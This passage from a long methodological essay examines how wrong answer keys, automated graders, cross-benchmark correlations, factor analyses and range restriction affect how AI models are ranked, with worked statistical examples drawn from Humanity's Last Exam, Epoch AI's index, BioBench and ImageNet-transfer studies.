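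A team at Alibaba has since rechecked the whole test in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team had outside experts judge each question, answer and explanation, ran several leading models on each question eight times, and left the decision to its own specialists. The specialists passed 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the rest, which produced 1,143 corrected questions. The other 689 remain uncertain because the experts could not agree or lacked the knowledge to decide.

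The share of wrong keys is below 73%, because many repairs changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scores, and others fixed notation. The published scores suggest that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect a score. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set and 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If all of the gain came from those questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the test. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

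Among the faulty answers, 97% in biology and medicine and 71% in chemistry were simply incorrect. One answer key attributed a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, to damage in the reticular formation, but the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain. A chemistry question gave molecular masses that made it impossible to solve.

The repaired keys may lean toward answers that models tend to give, because models helped to flag suspicious keys and propose replacements. Experts made the final choice, but the gains of 30 to 40 points on the changed questions are probably still somewhat inflated. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, which were among those tested. The gains reported for each model differ by up to a point between the paper's text and its table.

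### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

Ríos attributes the errors to how the organizers chose questions. They accepted a question with an exact answer only if every model they tried failed it. A correct response is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so almost every question with a wrong key passes this filter.

The effect can be large. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If authors had written a wrong answer key in 5% of attempts, nearly all of those 3,500 wrong keys would have survived, making up about 27% of the 13,000. The 5% is an assumption, and the attempts were not all separate questions because authors could revise a question and try again. Still, a modest rate of human error is enough to produce something like FutureHouse's figure unless later reviewers catch the mistakes.

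Other tests that select for difficulty run the same risk. MMMU-Pro dropped the questions that text-only models could solve, and questions with a wrong answer key were less likely to be dropped. People then reviewed the remaining questions. LifeSciBench has 750 tasks, 171 of which no model passed in any attempt. Some of those 171 must be very hard, but any tasks with a faulty rubric are likely to be among them too, so an auditor with limited time should start there.

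### How closely experts agree

These audits provide little evidence about errors in image questions. FutureHouse left those questions out. Zhai and colleagues checked them, and they make up about 14% of Humanity's Last Exam, but the team reported errors by subject, not separately for questions with images, and tested the models on text alone. Answer keys for image questions have an extra source of error because the expert must first interpret the image. Two biologists with the same knowledge of a cell line may still count different numbers of overlapping cells.

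Researchers often measure agreement between two experts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. The formula is κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of cases on which the experts agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Imagine two reviewers who each check the same 100 keys from an image test:

| | Reviewer 2 accepts | Reviewer 2 rejects |
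|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Reviewer 1 rejects | 10 | 10 |

The two reviewers agree on 80 of the 100 keys, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each accepts 80% and rejects 20%, so by chance they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes *p*ₑ 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, which is much weaker agreement than 80% suggests. If each reviewer had rejected half of the keys and they had still agreed on 80, *p*ₑ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60.

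Raw agreement can be high simply because reviewers accept nearly every answer. LifeSciBench's 90% agreement rule does not correct for this, and experts who each accepted 95% of answers regardless of merit would meet it on most tasks.

The table also shows why audits of the same test report such different error rates. Of the 100 keys, 30 count as wrong if either reviewer's objection is enough, but only 10 do if both must object, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

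### The highest score a model can reach

A model that answers every question correctly loses a point wherever the answer key is wrong, so it scores 100% minus the share of wrong keys. On the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, that score would be about 71% by FutureHouse's count of wrong keys and 82% by the organizers'. A model that scores well above the true figure must be giving some of the key's wrong answers, which would suggest that it saw the published keys in training.

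The ceiling can also be estimated without an audit if two experts solve the same questions independently. Suppose their answers match on 80% of the questions. If the experts are equally accurate, their mistakes are unrelated, and two wrong answers never coincide, each expert is right on √0.80, or about 89%, of the questions. A perfect model would then score about 89% against either expert's key. Using the majority answer of three such experts as the key would raise this to about 97%.

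Extra rounds like this are practical for some image tests. At the 16 minutes per attempt reported for VIALS, one more expert pass through all 161 questions would take about 43 hours, while a single problem in GeneBench-Pro takes 20 to 40 hours.

This estimate assumes that each question has one right answer and that disagreements are mistakes. When two answers are both defensible, as in many research plans, even a perfect model can't know which one the answer key uses. Consulting more experts won't remove that limit, but the test's makers can accept both answers.

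### When wrong keys change the order of models

Suppose that 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong and that model A's true score is two points higher than model B's. If both models score the same on the questions with wrong keys, A still ranks above B, but the measured gap shrinks to 1.8 points because only the other 90% of questions contribute to it.

The order is wrong if A leads only because the faulty keys favor it. Correcting the keys for the affected tenth of questions changes the overall gap by a tenth of the change in A's lead on those questions. To cancel a two-point overall lead, A's lead on them has to fall by 20 points, for example from 10 points ahead to 10 behind.

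In the scores that Zhai and colleagues report for the changed questions, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 4.6 points under the old keys and trailed it by 3.6 under the new ones, a swing of 8.1 points (the gaps are rounded). GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first on these questions. The largest swing between any two of the seven models was 9.6 points. If 10% of a benchmark's keys were wrong, a swing of that size on the faulty questions would change the overall gap by about one point, which is too little to erase a two-point lead. Erasing it would take faults in about 21% of the questions, and Humanity's Last Exam had about 26%.

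Even there, the models' order on the full set stayed the same, except that the new keys broke a tie. The rank correlation between the old and new scores is 0.99 on the full set and about 0.85 on the changed questions alone. Wrong keys at this rate are therefore unlikely to explain a near-zero correlation between two tests, at least for models whose scores differ as much as these, which originally ranged from 20% to 40%. Wrong keys matter more when models have similar scores. The new keys cut Gemini 3 Pro's overall lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9, and a drop of that size would have erased a two-point lead.

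The choice of questions usually makes a two-point lead more uncertain than errors in the expert answers do. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their scores is roughly 1.96 × √(0.20/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions.

| Test | Questions | Margin on the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| VIALS | 161 | ±6.9 |
| LifeSciBench | 750 | ±3.2 |
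| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | ±2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | ±1.8 |

The margin of error is smaller when two models are similar, because they disagree on fewer questions, and when scores are averaged over several attempts. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, a test needs about 1,900 questions to establish a two-point gap when all the answer keys are correct. If 10% of the keys are wrong, it needs about 2,100, because the errors shrink the measured gap.

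If 10% of a test's answer key is wrong, a two-point lead is trustworthy on roughly 2,000 questions or more, unless the leader scores about 20 points higher than its rival on the questions whose keyed answers are wrong. The most likely cause of so large a gap is memorization, because a model that has learned the published answers gets credit for the wrong ones too. A biologist who looks only at the 321 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam can't rely on a two-point lead, because the margin of error is about ±4.9 points. With 29% of those keyed answers wrong, a gap of only seven points on the affected questions would also be enough to account for the whole lead.

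### Automated graders

When an answer key is wrong, an automated grader normally carries the error into the score. Humanity's Last Exam uses OpenAI's o3-mini as its grader, with a prompt instructing it to judge only whether the model's answer matches the key, and not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This keeps the grading consistent, and short answers, like those in VIALS, leave the grader little room for error.

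Rubrics leave the grader much more to decide. Liu and colleagues had experts check LifeSciBench's automated grader, and they say they report the correlation between expert and automated scores, the average size of the differences, and the agreement on pass or fail, but none of these figures appears in the paper or its appendix.

The missing figures matter because even a small error rate adds up over a long rubric. If a grader agreed with experts on 95% of a task's roughly 25 criteria, and its mistakes were independent, it would make at least one mistake on 72% of answers. Many of these mistakes would cancel out or be worth only a point or two. But when a 100-point rubric has 25 criteria, each is worth four points on average, so one mistake can change the verdict on any answer within about four points of the 70% pass mark.

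*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of laboratory decisions, compared automated and expert marks. The category averages differed by only −0.59 to +1.39 points, but similar averages do not show how often the two marks agreed on individual answers.

An overly generous grader does little harm to a ranking of models if it is equally generous to all of them, but a lot if it is more generous to some than to others. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, using 204 text-only questions from US astronomy Olympiads. GPT-5 marked each answer as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then re-marked the answers from five of the models.

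| Model | Score from GPT-5 (%) | Score from Claude (%) | Identical marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65.4 | 66.9 | 88.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.1 | 53.2 | 62.3 |
| AstroSage 70B | 33.3 | 36.3 | 86.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32.8 | 48.8 | 60.8 |

The top three models kept their order, but the bottom two changed places even though no answers had changed. AstroSage, a model trained on astronomy, went from leading GPT-OSS 20B by half a point to trailing it by 12.5 points. This swing is larger than any that the corrected answer keys caused in Humanity's Last Exam, and it applied to the whole test rather than a quarter of it.

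The graders disagreed most about Gemma and GPT-OSS 20B, and Claude gave both higher scores. GPT-5 did not consistently favor OpenAI's models, since Claude scored GPT-OSS 20B 16 points higher than GPT-5 did and scored GPT-5.5 only 1.5 points lower. Lama and colleagues did not have astronomers mark the answers, so their results show that the choice of grader matters but not which grader was right. Two graders could also agree and both be wrong.

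Simpler automatic measures are no substitute for marking. Lama and colleagues also scored the answers by their resemblance to the reference solution. Across the models, BLEU, a common measure of shared wording, had a correlation of −0.60 with the GPT-5 marks, so models whose wording was closer to the official solution tended to do worse on the physics.

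## Correlation studies that favour general scores

Wrong answer keys and uneven graders can reorder models with close scores, but benchmarks on very different subjects tend to rank a wide range of models in much the same order. This consistency is the best argument for general scores, and several groups have measured how closely the rankings agree.

### How often benchmarks agree

Epoch AI sorted 17 benchmarks into math, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated the rank correlation for every pair. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Epoch AI's methods note swaps the two figures, presumably by mistake.) Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the medians are more reliable than any single correlation.

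These correlations are easier to interpret as how often two tests agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better. If scores follow a bell curve, tests with a rank correlation of 0.79 agree roughly 80% of the time and tests with a rank correlation of 0.68 about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone choosing a model for math would therefore pick the better one about five percentage points less often with coding scores than with scores from another math test.

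Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, relies on this agreement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. This puts all the models on one scale, which allows comparisons between two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

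Ho and colleagues say they chose a single number for simplicity, and don't believe it fully describes a model. The formula still fits fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures measure fit rather than forecasting, because the program had already used those scores.

Ho and colleagues also compared the index with the "time horizons" published by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes at a given success rate. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Six of those 18 explained more than the index, including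 FrontierMath at 97%, but each had results for at most 13 of the models, about half as many as the index covered. This check can't be repeated cleanly with newer versions of the index, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists time horizons among the inputs.

Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

### How factor analysis works

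A factor analysis checks whether a few hidden quantities could produce all the correlations in a table of scores. The table has one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst puts the columns on a common scale, by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. The next step is to suppose that one hidden ability lies behind all the scores, so that model *i*'s score on benchmark *j* is

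*z*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*f*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *f* is the model's ability, *λ* (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and *e* is whatever is specific to that model on that benchmark. If this is right, the correlation between any two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose that coding and biology tests correlate at 0.72, coding and law at 0.63, and biology and law at 0.56. A single ability with loadings of 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for biology and 0.7 for law reproduces all three figures. This is weak evidence for a single ability, because three loadings can nearly always fit three correlations. Two image tests with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 on the same ability should correlate with each other at 0.30. If they actually correlate at 0.70, they share something that the other tests lack, and the analyst needs another factor to account for it.

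Parallel analysis is a common rule for deciding how many factors to keep. The analyst calculates the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each successive factor accounts for, and does the same for many tables of random numbers of the same size. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables.

### One factor or several

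Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this to a snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from July 6, 2026. The snapshot has 421 configurations (one model at one reasoning setting) with enough scores to include. The twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, physics, long documents and instruction following, plus four "economic" ones that imitate paid work, such as handling requests to a bank. Zhu's main results come from the only 96 configurations that have all twelve scores.

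The mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, because only the first eigenvalue exceeded its random-data value. The first was 9.53 out of a possible 12, against 1.79 for random data, and the second was 0.91, against 1.57.

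Zhu reports that the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that benchmarks share. Zhu had to extract three factors to calculate this share, although the rule supports only one, because a single factor would account for 100% by definition. The share rises to 90.2% with one row per distinct model and to 94.5% with ranks in place of scores, so 74.5% is, if anything, low.

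*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its data came from the same leaderboard, so it is not a fully independent confirmation.

Zhu also tested prediction, which is closer to what users of general scores need. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, for models not used to fit the formula. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero. The three factors also did better than the average on seven of the eight other benchmarks. So the scores contain more than one dimension, although parallel analysis was too strict to detect this with 96 rows.

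The gain is small. It holds for linear formulas, which fitted best, but reverses when Zhu uses decision-tree methods. The first of the three factors explained only 11% on its own, so the plain average is the better single-number summary.

The 77% result is impressive, but the task was easier than predicting expert work from exam scores. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the eleven predictors. Zhu did not test hiding all four at once, which would show whether academic scores alone can predict the kind of work people are paid to do.

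Even at 77%, a typical prediction missed by 0.47 standard deviations. If the misses are independent and normally distributed, the average is right about 93% of the time when it predicts that one model will beat another by a full standard deviation, but only about 56% of the time when the predicted lead is a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Fifty-six subjects

The case for general scores looks stronger still in a study of MMLU, a text-only multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to astronomy. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects to estimate each model's general ability and its ability in each subject. In 40 of the 56 subjects, the rank correlation between subject ability and general ability was above 0.98. Rankings in most sciences closely matched the general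 ranking, but those in mathematics did not.

| Subject | Rank correlation with the general ranking |
|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 1.000 |
| College biology | 0.997 |
| Astronomy | 0.991 |
| Virology | 0.981 |
| College chemistry | 0.964 |
| College physics | 0.928 |
| Machine learning | 0.847 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

The same bell-curve conversion as before implies that a correlation of 0.98 means two rankings agree on the order of about 94% of pairs of models, and 0.44 means they agree on about 65%. Subjects with few questions give noisier rankings, but that can't fully explain the low correlation for mathematics, because college physics has the fewest questions (91) and still reaches 0.928.

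Xie and colleagues' method raises these correlations. To get steadier estimates for subjects with few questions, they estimate each subject's results partly from data on the other subjects, which pulls its ranking toward the general one. The correlations between raw subject scores are lower, with a median of 0.916 and a range from 0.489 to 0.991.

Their procedure also gave zero weight to 19.6% of the questions, because stronger models were no more likely to get them right. Models answered only 17.1% of these questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many probably have incorrect answer keys or tempting wrong answers. They are concentrated in virology, college chemistry, law, logic and mathematics, so part of the agreement for virology comes from excluding questions on which general ability didn't help.

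The models were also unusually alike. About 98% were community-made variants of a small number of open models, and the data come from an archived leaderboard that includes none of today's leading models. The study is good evidence that text exams in biology and in medicine rank such models almost identically. A biologist comparing how much biology two models have learned from text probably doesn't need a separate text exam.

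### A deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two possible explanations for high correlations between benchmark scores. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and a developer has to work on each one, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers improve them at the same time.

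Both explanations fit the same correlations, but they imply different results on a specialist test. If one deep ability explains the correlations, a model that improves at coding and exams should also improve at reading gels, even if its developer never considered gels. If the contingent explanation is right, gel reading improves only when somebody pays for the right training data, and few customers ask for that skill. General scores would then predict performance well on the skills developers work on and poorly on neglected ones.

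Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent explanation in its own data. It used principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component had positive weights on every test and captured about half of the variation. The second was borderline significant, with positive weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on a video test, a test of simple physics in pictures, and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

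The simplest explanation is that the scores reflect the developer's priorities, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding and computer use. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) adds that the coding advantage has lasted through most generations of Claude. The math gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their general index value. This could be because Anthropic has begun to work harder on math, though the scores can't establish the cause. The evidence for "Claudiness" is weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because the component barely passed the test against random data and Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the table with estimates from similar models.

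Epoch AI proposes a better test: find a benchmark of something unusual that models have not trained on, and see whether scores on it follow general capability. A high correlation would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention, which could make low correlations look more common than they are.

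Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for models: Raven's matrices, which involve completing a pattern of shapes; a search for tokens hidden in boxes; and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The models' combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. This supports the idea that a general ability underlies both sets of scores, but the study compared only ten models, and the correlation's 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. The tests are also decades old, so the models' training data surely included descriptions of them, even if the particular puzzles were new.

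### Models from different years

Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the models span several years. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges this. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would rank the newer one higher.

In an invented example of how large the effect can be, three models date from 2026 and three from 2023, and the two tests rank the models in opposite orders within each year.

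| Model | Year | Rank on test A | Rank on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2026 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2026 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 2026 | 3 | 1 |
| S | 2023 | 4 | 6 |
| T | 2023 | 5 | 5 |
| U | 2023 | 6 | 4 |

Spearman's rho is 0.54, even though using test A to choose among the 2026 models would be worse than choosing at random. If the order within each year were random instead of reversed, rho would average 0.77, which is about what Epoch AI and Zhu report for real benchmarks. A correlation of that size therefore doesn't prove that tests rank models of the same age similarly.

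Real release dates are spread more evenly than this, and some older models beat newer ones. To estimate how much of the agreement comes from time, Zhu compared release dates with the first factor and found that they explain about half of its variation (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the straight-line trend with release date from every score and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With 96 rows, the size of that fall is very uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

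Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made much the same adjustment with 19 models and five text benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the benchmarks still correlated at 0.71 on average, down from 0.82. In both studies, parallel analysis still supported one factor after the adjustment. In Zhu's prediction test, release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variation in the hidden economic scores, while the average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. General scores therefore carry a good deal of information that release date does not.

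The adjustment probably removes too much for some purposes, because newer models really are better. A laboratory deciding whether to replace a model from 2023 should count that improvement, but the trend doesn't help in choosing among models released in the same few months. Correlations also usually fall when only similar models are compared (range restriction). Krakauer's first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after that. These figures come from eight, seven and four models, so they are only weak evidence that agreement has declined among recent models.

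### Few images in the evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text benchmarks. Zhu's twelve benchmarks, Krakauer's five and MMLU are all text tests. The leaderboard Zhu used had only one image test, MMMU-Pro, which Zhu left out of the main analysis. Only 204 of the leaderboard's 548 configurations had an MMMU-Pro score, and requiring one would have cut the 96 complete rows to at most 66. Zhu reserved MMMU-Pro for a supplementary check but reports no result with it.

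The few image tests in these studies tend to fit the general pattern less well. Two of the strongest negative weights in Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component were for video and picture tests. Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models did better than the index predicted on GeoBench, an image test, and several Claude models did worse. They read this as weak evidence that developers specialize.

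The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), rebuilt the index with four abilities instead of one. Visual puzzles ended up on a different axis from graduate science questions, and the four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-axis version. But only 6% of the score table was filled in, so the lab had to assume, among other things, that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. It also included groups of people as test-takers, and they may account for much of the split because people find the visual puzzles easy and the science questions hard.

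Haznitrama and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between tests. Their combined score followed the general average closely, but the image version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.68. That range is too wide to show that image skill is separate from general ability, but it makes a correlation as high as the text exams' 0.98 very unlikely. The matrices show only abstract shapes, so the result has little bearing on how well models read gels or micrographs.

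## Correlation studies on scientific images and among the top models

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) used nine large datasets of scientific images published by ecologists to check whether ImageNet, a general image test, ranks models correctly for scientific work. ImageNet is a collection of web photographs that a model sorts into 1,000 categories, most of them everyday objects and animals. Computer-vision researchers have ranked models by ImageNet accuracy for more than a decade.

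The 46 models in the study are image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers and can't answer questions by themselves. Multimodal models need a similar component to take in an image before their language model can reason about it, so the study is relevant to their visual perception but hardly at all to their reasoning.

### Nine ecology tasks

The nine tasks contain 3.1 million images. Four involve identifying the species of fungi, wild plants, dried plants in museum collections, and animals photographed by camera traps (automatic cameras left in the field). The others involve identifying types of plankton under a microscope, individual beluga whales, the traits of fish, and the behavior of mammals in drone footage and in web videos.

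Stevens kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its numerical outputs. Most tasks use macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the model's guesses for that category that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages these scores, weighting every category equally. If 90 of 100 camera-trap photos show deer and 10 show lynx, a program that always answers "deer" has an accuracy of 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 for deer and 0 for lynx, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47. This suits ecology, where rare species often matter most.

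ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average BioBench score, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.55. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, the rank correlation was 0.42. Stevens concludes that leaderboards based on web photos are no longer a reliable guide to progress on scientific images.

These are six of the eleven models that the paper lists, one from each model family:

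| Model | ImageNet (%) | BioBench average | Fungi | Museum plants | Behavior in web videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 43.5 | 39.0 | 65.2 | 73.9 |
| SigLIP | 87.8 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 41.7 | 34.2 | 64.3 | 57.1 |
| CLIP | 83.9 | 36.7 | 27.7 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 41.7 | 51.0 | 73.1 | 46.4 |
| BioCLIP | 58.5 | 34.3 | 40.6 | 52.6 | 35.7 |

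BioCLIP 2, trained on images of living things, scores nine points below SigLIP 2 on ImageNet but 12 points above it on fungi and eight points above it on museum plants. On mammal behavior in web videos, it scores more than 27 points below SigLIP 2. Their BioBench averages differ by less than two points, so neither the ImageNet score nor the BioBench average shows which model is better for a particular task.

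The same model leads on both ImageNet and BioBench, and the two tests rank the eleven listed models far more similarly than the headline figure suggests, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Leaving out the four models built for wildlife or biodiversity images raises the correlation to 0.99, because the other seven are in the same order on both tests apart from one tie. However, the listed models are the best of their families, and selecting them this way probably makes the two tests agree more. Most of the disagreement must lie among the other 35 models, many of which are smaller or lower-resolution versions.

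### How much the correlation falls

The confidence intervals don't support Stevens's reading that ImageNet stops being a useful predictor for the best models. The correlation is 0.55 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.64) across all models and 0.42 (0.15 to 0.65) among those above 75% ImageNet accuracy. The second interval contains the whole of the first, so the true correlation among the top models could easily be the same or slightly higher.

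The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the fall. In one passage, the correlation drops from 0.82 to 0.55 at the 75% mark. In the introduction, it is below 0.25, but for three individual tasks, and the tasks named in the text don't match those in the accompanying figure. One task in the figure is identifying beluga whales, where no listed model scores above 9.2%, although the best specialized method reaches 66.5%. When every model scores close to the floor, their order is largely due to chance, and no general test could predict it.

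Stevens also uses the correlations to estimate the chance that, of two models, the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on BioBench. The paper calculates this from Spearman's rho as (1 − *ρ*)/2 and gets 22% for all models and about 30% for the top models. But that formula is for Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order, so the share in the opposite order is (1 − τ)/2. Spearman's rho is usually larger than tau for the same data, so using it in the formula makes ImageNet look like a better predictor than it is.

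If the scores follow a bell curve, rho converts to the ordinary correlation by *r* = 2 sin(π*ρ*/6), and the share of pairs in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. A rho of 0.42 gives *r* = 0.436 and a share of 0.644, so about 36% of pairs are in the wrong order. A rho of 0.55 puts 31% in the wrong order. The correction makes ImageNet a worse predictor than Stevens reports, but it narrows the gap between the top models and the rest from about eight percentage points to five.

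### Range restriction

Correlations between benchmark scores fall when the models become more alike, even if nothing else changes. This effect is well known in human testing. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall, than among all adults, although being tall helps just as much in both groups.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Put both tests on a scale where the standard deviation is 1, and let a model's specialist score be

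*y* = *rx* + *e*

where *x* is its general score, *r* is the correlation, and *e* is everything the general test misses, with variance 1 − *r*². Now keep only the top models, so that the standard deviation of *x* shrinks to *u*. The part of *y* that comes from *x* now has variance *r*²*u*², while the variance of *e* is still 1 − *r*². The correlation among the remaining models is therefore

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

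With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.3, the numerator is 0.24 and the denominator is √0.4176, or 0.646, so the correlation drops to 0.37 even though the regression line relating the two scores is unchanged.

| Spread of general scores, compared with all models | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 54% |

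The narrower range of ImageNet accuracy among the top models would be enough to lower the BioBench correlation from 0.55 to 0.42 if *u*, the ratio of their standard deviation to that of the full set, were 0.7. Among the eleven listed models, the standard deviation is 20.9 points, and among the six above 75% it is 3.2 points, so *u* is about 0.15 and the formula predicts a correlation of only about 0.1. The ratio for all 46 models will be different, but the drop would need another explanation only if that ratio were above 0.7. If anything, ImageNet accuracy predicts BioBench scores better among the top models than a straight line through all 46 would suggest, probably because several wildlife models combine a low ImageNet score with a respectable one on BioBench.

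Even so, the general score does little to help a buyer choose among the top models. In the example with *r* = 0.8, the general test explains 64% of the variation in specialist scores among all models but only 14% among the top ones. The top models' specialist scores still have 65% of their original spread, since most of it comes from *e*. Top models with almost the same general score can therefore differ a good deal on specialist work. A specialist test is most useful for comparing these models, provided it is accurate enough to measure the difference.

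Because of range restriction, a falling correlation alone doesn't show that the general test has stopped predicting specialist scores. A better check is the slope of the fitted line, which is how many more points a model scores on the specialist test for each extra point on the general one. Selecting models by their general score makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it.

### The slopes on real-world images

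Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, published slopes as well as correlations. They took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, retrained each one on six practical tasks, and tuned the training settings carefully for every combination. They chose datasets that people had collected to solve a real problem, because earlier work had found consistent gains on datasets scraped from the web. Across all 19 models, the scores on the six tasks seemed to rise with ImageNet accuracy. Above 70% the relation became much weaker:

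| Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Eye disease in retinal photographs | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Location of proteins in cells | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A model ten points better on ImageNet would gain about three points at locating proteins, one point on camera traps, and half a point or less on the other four tasks. Melanoma has the highest correlation but one of the flattest slopes, so ImageNet scores predict the order of the models moderately well, but the models differ so little that it hardly matters which one a clinic picks. Range restriction cannot flatten a slope, so these slopes are better evidence than BioBench's results that gains on a general image test had stopped improving performance on some scientific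 tasks.

A flat slope can also mean that a task is easy and every model has reached its limit. Four of the tasks came from public competitions, so Fang and colleagues checked this by comparing their models with the winning entries. On the retinal photographs, the winner, which combined several models and used extra training images, scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. Fang and colleagues got an older 50-layer network to 0.896 and a deeper 152-layer one to 0.890 by using more training data and more varied versions of each image. The models therefore had room to improve on this task, but not through higher ImageNet accuracy.

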